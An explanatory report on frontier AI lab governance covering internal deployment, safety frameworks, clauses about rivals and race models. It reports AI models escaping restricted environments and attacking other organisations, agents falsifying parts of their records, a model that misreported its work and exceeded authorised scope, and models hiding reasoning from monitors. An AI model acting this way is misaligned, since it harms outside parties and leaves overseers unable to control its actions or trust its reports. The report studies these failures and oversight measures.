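A lab can assess a model's risk before training it, by estimating what the model might be able to do and checking what the training will reward. In an experiment that shows why this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards) that made cheating possible. In later simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. When Anthropic froze changes to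 its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of them.

The lab should assess the risk again before staff start using the model, because it may be more capable than expected. A model that will only summarise documents doesn't need the passwords that a model repairing the lab's servers would. Limits on tools and network access reduce the damage from a mistake, though they make some work slower and some tests less realistic. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, so a lab needs monitoring as well in case isolation fails.

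Monitoring has to cover every kind of internal use. Before July, OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents but not the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic spent the spring improving its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies had protected everyday work better than the tests in which they asked models to carry out attacks. Agents' records also need protection, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of them in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

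Staged access starts with a small group and low-risk work, inside a lab as well as outside. Someone must also have the authority to stop a run or withdraw the model, even if that delays a project. The June alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs. But if the leaders who handled the July outage had known what the on-call staff found, they might not have resumed cyber testing so quickly. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

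### The gap between internal and public models

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal system and the best one the public can use. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Outsiders can rarely measure the gap, because they can't test the internal model. Labs can partly remedy this by letting outside evaluators work inside the lab, as METR began doing at Anthropic in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

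Holding back a release keeps a dangerous ability from most criminals, but it doesn't prevent theft or another incident like the one in July. It may also widen the gap between the lab's best model and the one the public and governments know, because the next model arrives sooner if the lab uses its best one to speed up its own research. Internal use has safety advantages, since the lab knows every user and can record everything the model does. But these advantages only help if the lab uses them, and in July OpenAI's test models had fewer safeguards than the products it sold.

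In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and those models may share errors that an outside assessor would catch. Other labs may also count differently.

The 26% figure is a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster research is moving. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI has made its research significantly faster, but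 probably not twice as fast. Even so, Claude's share rose from under 1% in only six months. If this continues, AI systems will do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and most of that work will happen before any release.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The warnings appeared in an Axios report of 24 November 2026 that drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to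 stop altogether.

The employees were anonymous, and outsiders can't check claims about models they have never used. Anthropic's September findings make the claim about misleading explanations more credible, because they include weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote did not always match its internal state. Neither company dismissed the concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

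### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers labs' internal use of their models. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law doesn't require the state's approval before a lab starts using a model.

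Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face attack. The attack might still count as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This law therefore may not require a lab to report accidentally breaking into another company.

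New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, including on internal use, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act ties most of its duties for general-purpose models to placing a model on the European market, and generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. A lab must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for "systemic risk", and it may learn this before training ends. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess such risks throughout a model's life, including during development. These duties can apply before a model's release if the lab plans to sell it in Europe, but they may not cover a research model that no customer will ever use.

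## How does a lab decide that a system is safe enough, and how do rivals enter the decision?

California doesn't require labs to get state approval before using or selling a model, so each company decides whether its model is safe enough. The leading labs do this under a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities or risks require which protections before development or release continues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the protections fall short, and the companies may change their rules as they learn more.

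### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause it: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each new frontier model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

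Staff then compare the results with two thresholds. A "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. A High model needs protections against misuse before release, and a Critical model also needs protections during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

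The protections have to cover both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. To stop malicious users, OpenAI might rely on refusals, monitoring or vetting. For harm from the model itself, OpenAI might show that the model follows instructions reliably, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need. Staff collect the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it works and how much risk remains.

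OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Only the board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions, can overrule the chief executive.

Anthropic's process centres on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The report covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and what protects against it. Outside experts must review the report in some cases. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", and when a model reaches one, a company body such as its AGI Safety Council must approve the response.

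### Where judgment replaces measurement

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't easily rule one out. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It therefore decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

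Some thresholds are hard to measure. A model is High in self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that a full generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI could confirm this only after months of the acceleration it wants to catch. The framework therefore includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but someone has to judge when an agent does.

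Deciding whether the protections are adequate also takes judgment. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that this makes the text a weak commitment. Two labs could follow the same procedure, find the same remaining risk and reach opposite decisions.

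A numerical limit would also be hard to meet. Suppose a lab wants to show that a model exceeds its instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. To be 95% confident, it would need about 3,000 independent test tasks with no failures. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million. The test tasks must also resemble real work closely enough for the model to behave the same way. In 2026, Claude models attacked real companies after mistaking them for simulations.

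When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, its 2025 Preparedness Framework contained no standard for protections at that level. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until one existed, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, when it already suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had to decide how much protection was enough while preparing to release the model, when it had the most to lose from a strict standard.

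OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks, in late July 2026 and divided its work among other teams, according to the Financial Times. The teams that build the protections may now understand the risks better, but OpenAI no longer has a separate group whose main job is to look for the worst cases.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes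 relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, which OpenAI calls laziness. Persistence is useful in a system that works for hours without help, but it also makes the system more likely to push past a limit, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it posted its results on GitHub.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal by saying that any work on safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate would make the final decision.

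Outsiders can't check how strict the safety standard was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports, without naming them, two safety evaluations in which the model did worse than the previous version. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is reassuring only to the extent that the predecessor was safe. UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

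The decision also differs from those OpenAI designed its thresholds for. A model that misreports its own work may have no new ability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, so thresholds based only on capability would have missed the problem that the tests revealed. But the framework does list lying to the user as evidence that a model doesn't follow instructions reliably, and OpenAI needs that reliability to trust a capable model with real work.

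OpenAI gave up the release but kept developing the Astra line, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. It lost some sales and attention because of the delay but was still one of the two top-ranked labs in late October. A lab with a weaker product on the market might have found the same decision much harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, cites the shelved model as an example of how the company's reviews work. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

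### Safety cases

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed stricter rules for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

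A safety case requires the lab to explain why a model is safe, and reviewers can challenge each step of the argument. If the lab only tests for signs of danger, a model passes when the tests find nothing, even if the tests are poor. For example, a lab might argue that an agent can't harm outsiders because it has no internet connection. A reviewer would ask how the lab knows this, what happens if a connection is open by mistake, and who would notice. These questions would have been useful before the July attack on Hugging Face.

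Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically. It hopes for a clear argument that others can check and that ideally puts an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe, and it has sketched what such arguments, called safety cases, could look like. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares current safety cases for AI with those in industries that have used them for much longer, and finds that the AI versions have serious limitations.

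OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that AI is harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend cleaning up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, and measuring how often it recognises that it is being tested. They also recommend that labs let their models attack the isolated test environments to find gaps, and store agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

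Another recommendation is to pause a run automatically after a serious alert. On 20 September, eight days before the guidelines appeared, an OpenAI model in training got around its network limits and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. An automatic pause would have removed most of that delay, but a policy of automatic pauses would also stop some harmless runs.

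These precautions take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for training or serving customers.

### The clauses about rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made pausing depend on Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the policy as saying that Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

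A significant lead is rare, since another model typically overtakes the top one within weeks. If Anthropic measured its lead by public models, the commitment would seldom apply. A powerful internal model could give it a larger lead, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that. The commitment's wording also refers to Anthropic's own belief about its lead.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, though version 3.4 still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Some revisions were small, and Anthropic describes the text changes in version 3.1 as minor clarifications. But a company that can rewrite its policy five times in under five months can't be held to it as it could be to a law or a contract.

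In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, which allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

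The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum. If a rival releases a model with almost no protections, OpenAI could weaken its own protections a great deal and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk is stricter as written, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and once a rival has released a dangerous model, it is easier to argue that another one adds little risk.

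Rivals can affect OpenAI's decision even when it doesn't use this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework doesn't require a separate announcement when a rival's model changes the decision. The capability thresholds are less exposed to rivals' releases. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make the same ability look less dangerous.

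Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections are much less effective unless the whole field adopts them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other organisations do. Anthropic's clause depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, OpenAI's on what a careless rival has released, and Google DeepMind's on how many others take similar precautions.

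### How a risk can go uncounted

OpenAI's clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist anyway. The idea is sensible in many cases, because a lab that ignored its rivals completely would sometimes deny people a useful system without making anyone safer. Anthropic relied on the same idea when it objected to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

The difficulty arises when several labs reason this way about one another. Suppose, for illustration, that the availability of a new system adds a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and that a rival will release an equally capable system in two months. The first lab reasons that its own release adds risk only until then. It counts two twelfths of 1%, or about 0.17%, and decides that the benefits outweigh that risk.

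Two other labs have similar systems nearly ready and make the same calculation. Each expects a rival's system to be available within two months whether or not it releases its own, so each counts at most two months of risk, or 0.17%. All three release, and the world faces the full risk of 1% a year, which no lab included in its assessment. If all three had waited a year, they would have avoided that year's risk entirely.

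The small figure also assumes that the rival's release date doesn't depend on what the first lab does. Suppose instead that the rival would wait a full year if the first lab waited, but will release in two months if the first lab releases now. Releasing now then brings the risk forward by 12 months and adds the full 1%. If the first lab thinks the rival is equally likely to respond this way or to release in two months regardless, the average is seven months, or about 0.58%, more than three times the figure for a fixed date. Labs watch one another's launches closely, so they have good reason to expect some response.

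Two equally capable systems may carry different risks. If one lab publishes its model's weights and its rival keeps its own model closed, only the rival can later withdraw access. Even if both models are closed, the second gives attackers another set of filters to try and thieves another company to target. Each lab would need to account for these risks even when it is certain that a rival will release.

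### The case for looking at rivals, and the critics' answer

The main argument for these clauses is that a lab that stops alone hands the lead to less careful labs. It would lose customers and researchers, and therefore influence over how others behave. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an Anthropic employee who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, adds that the old policy was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay admits that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

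An episode from early 2026 supports part of this argument, that a rival can quickly take over work one lab turns down. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Axios reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may not have been much less careful than Anthropic.

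Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues that a lab near the front can raise standards at other labs. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi accepts that this can work but argues that a lab in second place could do the same, since it can also hire people who care about safety. Thezvi adds that Anthropic pushes others to go faster by trying to lead.

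Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the labs for the competitive pressure they face. He told Axios, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the companies spent years resisting broad regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He had already objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

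Another objection is that a lab can't be trusted to recognise when it should stop. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would know. Amodei says that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. If a lab commits to stop only when the danger is serious enough and it is far enough ahead, it can judge both conditions in its own favour.

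The defence of these clauses is strongest when the alternative is a long halt to all frontier work, which rivals could use to overtake. It is much weaker when the alternative is a particular safeguard or a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while rivals were close behind, and Anthropic delayed a training run for security reasons after loosening its policy. Labs can therefore be more cautious than their clauses require. The clauses matter most when a delay would be long and expensive, which is also when a written commitment would be most useful.

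### What scorecards and testing times can show

If competition makes labs less careful, they might spend less time testing their systems. Reports in April 2025 said that testing times had fallen, and The Decoder repeated the claim that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The reported figures came from second-hand accounts, not first-hand records of testing hours, so they can't establish how much the time fell.

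OpenAI's framework offers better evidence, though it does not give the hours spent on testing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up with a "faster cadence". It therefore runs automated tests on every model and saves slower studies for cases that seem to need them. The pace of releases thus influenced how OpenAI tests, but the tests did not necessarily get worse, since an automated test can check thousands of cases in the time an expert needs for a few.

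A useful record would state how long testers had the finished model, which safeguards they could switch off, what they asked to have fixed, and whether the lab changed its launch date as a result. Even then, a short test while rivals were also racing to launch would be weak evidence by itself that the lab had rushed, because it might have had a simpler model to test or done more of the work during training.

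Outside groups, including Tegmark's institute, grade labs on their safety practices. These scorecards make it easier to see which companies publish a framework or let outsiders test their models. But graders rely largely on published documents and what the companies tell them, so they can overrate a lab that doesn't follow its detailed policy and underrate one that keeps careful procedures secret. Grades also can't show how competition affects a lab's safety practices, because there is no similar lab without rivals to compare it with.

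Labs now write separate documents for regulators, which makes grading even harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework for California's law. Thezvi takes this as a sign that labs could satisfy an auditor with one document while making their real decisions under another.

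The clearest evidence that competition affects these decisions is in the labs' own policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written that their precautions may depend on what other developers do, and Anthropic's statement replaced a firmer commitment. The policies show that the labs want room to respond to rivals, but not how often a rival has changed a decision. To find that out, outsiders would need to see the internal recommendations behind releases, including those that a chief executive overruled.

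## Why would more competing labs make each one less careful?

Researchers can't rerun OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with only one rival lab, so they build simplified models of a race in which they can add a lab and keep everything else the same. Depending on the model, a careless lab may skip precautions, spend too little on safety, push its research too fast or release a product before it knows enough about it. In most of the models, labs take less care for one or both of two reasons. A lab that holds back may lose the prize to a rival, and it bears only part of the danger it creates by pressing ahead.

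### A race between two teams

The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

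A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity, or hostility, between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and once both are at 0.9, each would gain by going down to 0.8.

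The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. A team that went further, to 0.4, would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.24, slightly less than the 0.25 it gets at 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if neither had cut safety.

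The general rule comes from comparing what a team gains and loses from a very small cut in safety. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth the safety level times the enmity, e. But the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins one time in n. The gain and loss are equal when safety is μ/(e × n), so teams choose this level, up to a maximum of 1.

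A team's precautions affect the outcome only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, so it loses less by being reckless. In the example, adding a third team lowers each team's safety from a half to a third and raises the chance of disaster to 67%. Adding a fourth raises it to 75%.

Less hostile teams take fewer risks. If the enmity in the example is 0.5, two teams choose total safety, but adding a third raises the chance of disaster to 33%. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because talent then counts for more in the race than shortcuts do. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, teams choose total safety even when there are three or four of them.

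### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
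| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it chose a higher one, the second team would find it worthwhile to undercut it. By similar logic, Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on a significant lead.

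An extra team can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three, then rises to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues still think that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that merging them is usually better.

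The leading labs are probably closest to the case where every team knows how capable the others are, since public tests rank their AI systems every week. In that case, an extra team never lowers the risk. But rivals can't measure a lab's unreleased systems, and there is no single finish line. The teams in the model also choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a rival can make a lab less careful than for estimating how much.

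Enmity may be easier to change than the number of labs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge that the winner will give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing the race less bad, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose two teams have full enmity and full information, and the winner gives away half. If the teams consider such a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.63 and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. The pledge works only if the teams believe the winner will keep it, even though the winner may by then be powerful enough to break it.

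### What a month of delay costs a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how fast labs go rather than how many precautions they skip. In the paper's model, each lab divides its computing power among research that makes its AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research.

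The race, which Gan calls the takeoff period, begins with an AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard is the chance that the labs lose control of their systems in a given month of this period, if they haven't already. Going slower gives safety research more time to make each new level of capability less dangerous, but it also means more months with dangerous systems. In Gan's main case, delay reduces the overall danger.

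Suppose three labs are level, and one of them considers arriving a month later. The delay has two costs for that lab:

- Everything the lab will earn comes a month later. At a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, this costs it 0.25% of what it expects to gain.
- The lab becomes less likely to win the main commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, which corresponds to a value of 0.075 for κ (kappa), the reward for arriving early. Starting from a one-in-three chance, a month's delay costs the lab κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points.

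To compare the two costs, we need a value for the prize. Gan assumes it is three times B, the value of the business each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. A level lab can therefore expect B plus a third of 3B, or 2B. Lowering its chance of winning the 3B prize by 1.7 percentage points costs it 0.05B, which is 2.5% of 2B. The full cost of the month is 2.75%.

The benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Let V be the reduction in hazard if all three labs took one more month. Each lab's system accounts for a third of the danger, so a lab that delays alone achieves only V/3, and it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%. For any number of labs N, with π as the prize's share of the total value at stake for all labs together, the condition is

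V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

**V ≥ N r + κ(N − 1)π**

Delay is worthwhile for a lab only if the benefit exceeds the right-hand side. For three labs, that is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If all the labs had to delay together, none would fall behind and they would count the whole reduction in danger, so the benefit would only have to exceed r, which is 0.25%.

### Two, three and four labs

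An additional lab raises both parts of the hurdle. The first part, N r, rises because each lab accounts for a smaller share of the danger, so delaying alone achieves less. The second part rises because each lab has one more rival that could win the prize. π falls as labs are added, which offsets some of this increase. The prize stays at 3B while the total value grows by B with each lab, so π is 3/5 with two labs, 3/6 with three and 3/7 with four. But N − 1 grows faster than π shrinks, so the second part still rises.

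| Labs | π | N r | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Labs speed up until another month of delay would be worth as much as the hurdle. In the main case, a month of delay is worth more the faster labs are going, so a higher hurdle leads to a faster race. Adding a third lab matters much more than adding a fourth, partly because four labs already go as fast as they can. They reserve 5% of their computing power for safety research, so they can't spend more than 95% on capabilities. A fifth lab raises the hurdle but doesn't change the pace or the chance of catastrophe.

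These percentages don't measure or forecast the real risk. The 75% for three labs is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies go at full speed for 18 months. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to match. The model produces the other two figures, 53% and 81%, but they depend on the same inputs, so they show how a race would respond to the number of labs if that scenario were right.

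### How much depends on the prize

The pace depends on how much arriving early matters, as well as on the number of labs. If arriving early mattered half as much, three labs would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the chance with two labs in the main case. If it mattered twice as much, three labs would race as hard as four do in the table. Making it easier for customers to switch to a better model that arrives later could therefore reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor.

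Gan tests the two mechanisms by removing one at a time. If speed had no effect on who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still helped a lab win but each lab counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%. The race for the prize looks like the bigger problem here, but the two mechanisms reinforce each other. Because each lab counts only a third of the danger from its research, every private reason to hurry weighs three times as much as it would if the lab counted all of it.

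The balance changes if AI is less dangerous than the main case assumes. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. Labs would then slow down a little more if they counted all the danger they cause than if the race for the prize disappeared. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs choose the assumed 50%, because impatience alone already pushes them beyond it. In surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher's estimate is 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so Gan expects the right figure for the model to be higher, but readers who think the danger is small have reason to give the results less weight.

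The length of the takeoff period also matters. With κ unchanged, if the period lasts nine or 12 months at full speed, three labs spend the maximum 95% on racing, so another lab can't make them go faster. If the period lasts 36 months, they spend 33% on racing.

Labs in the model also offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But delay is less valuable when the technology is safer, so racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%.

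### If every lab adds its own danger

The table may understate the danger of extra labs. Gan assumes that, at a given pace, the total hazard stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab accounts for a third of it when there are three labs and a quarter when there are four. This isolates the effect of competition, but a new lab training its own powerful systems would normally be one more place where something could go wrong.

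Gan therefore also considers a version where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. A new rival no longer shrinks the share that a lab counts, so that part of the hurdle stays at 0.75%. The other part rises and then falls, because each lab has more rivals but the prize makes up less of the total value. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab may therefore become slightly more careful when a fourth or fifth joins.

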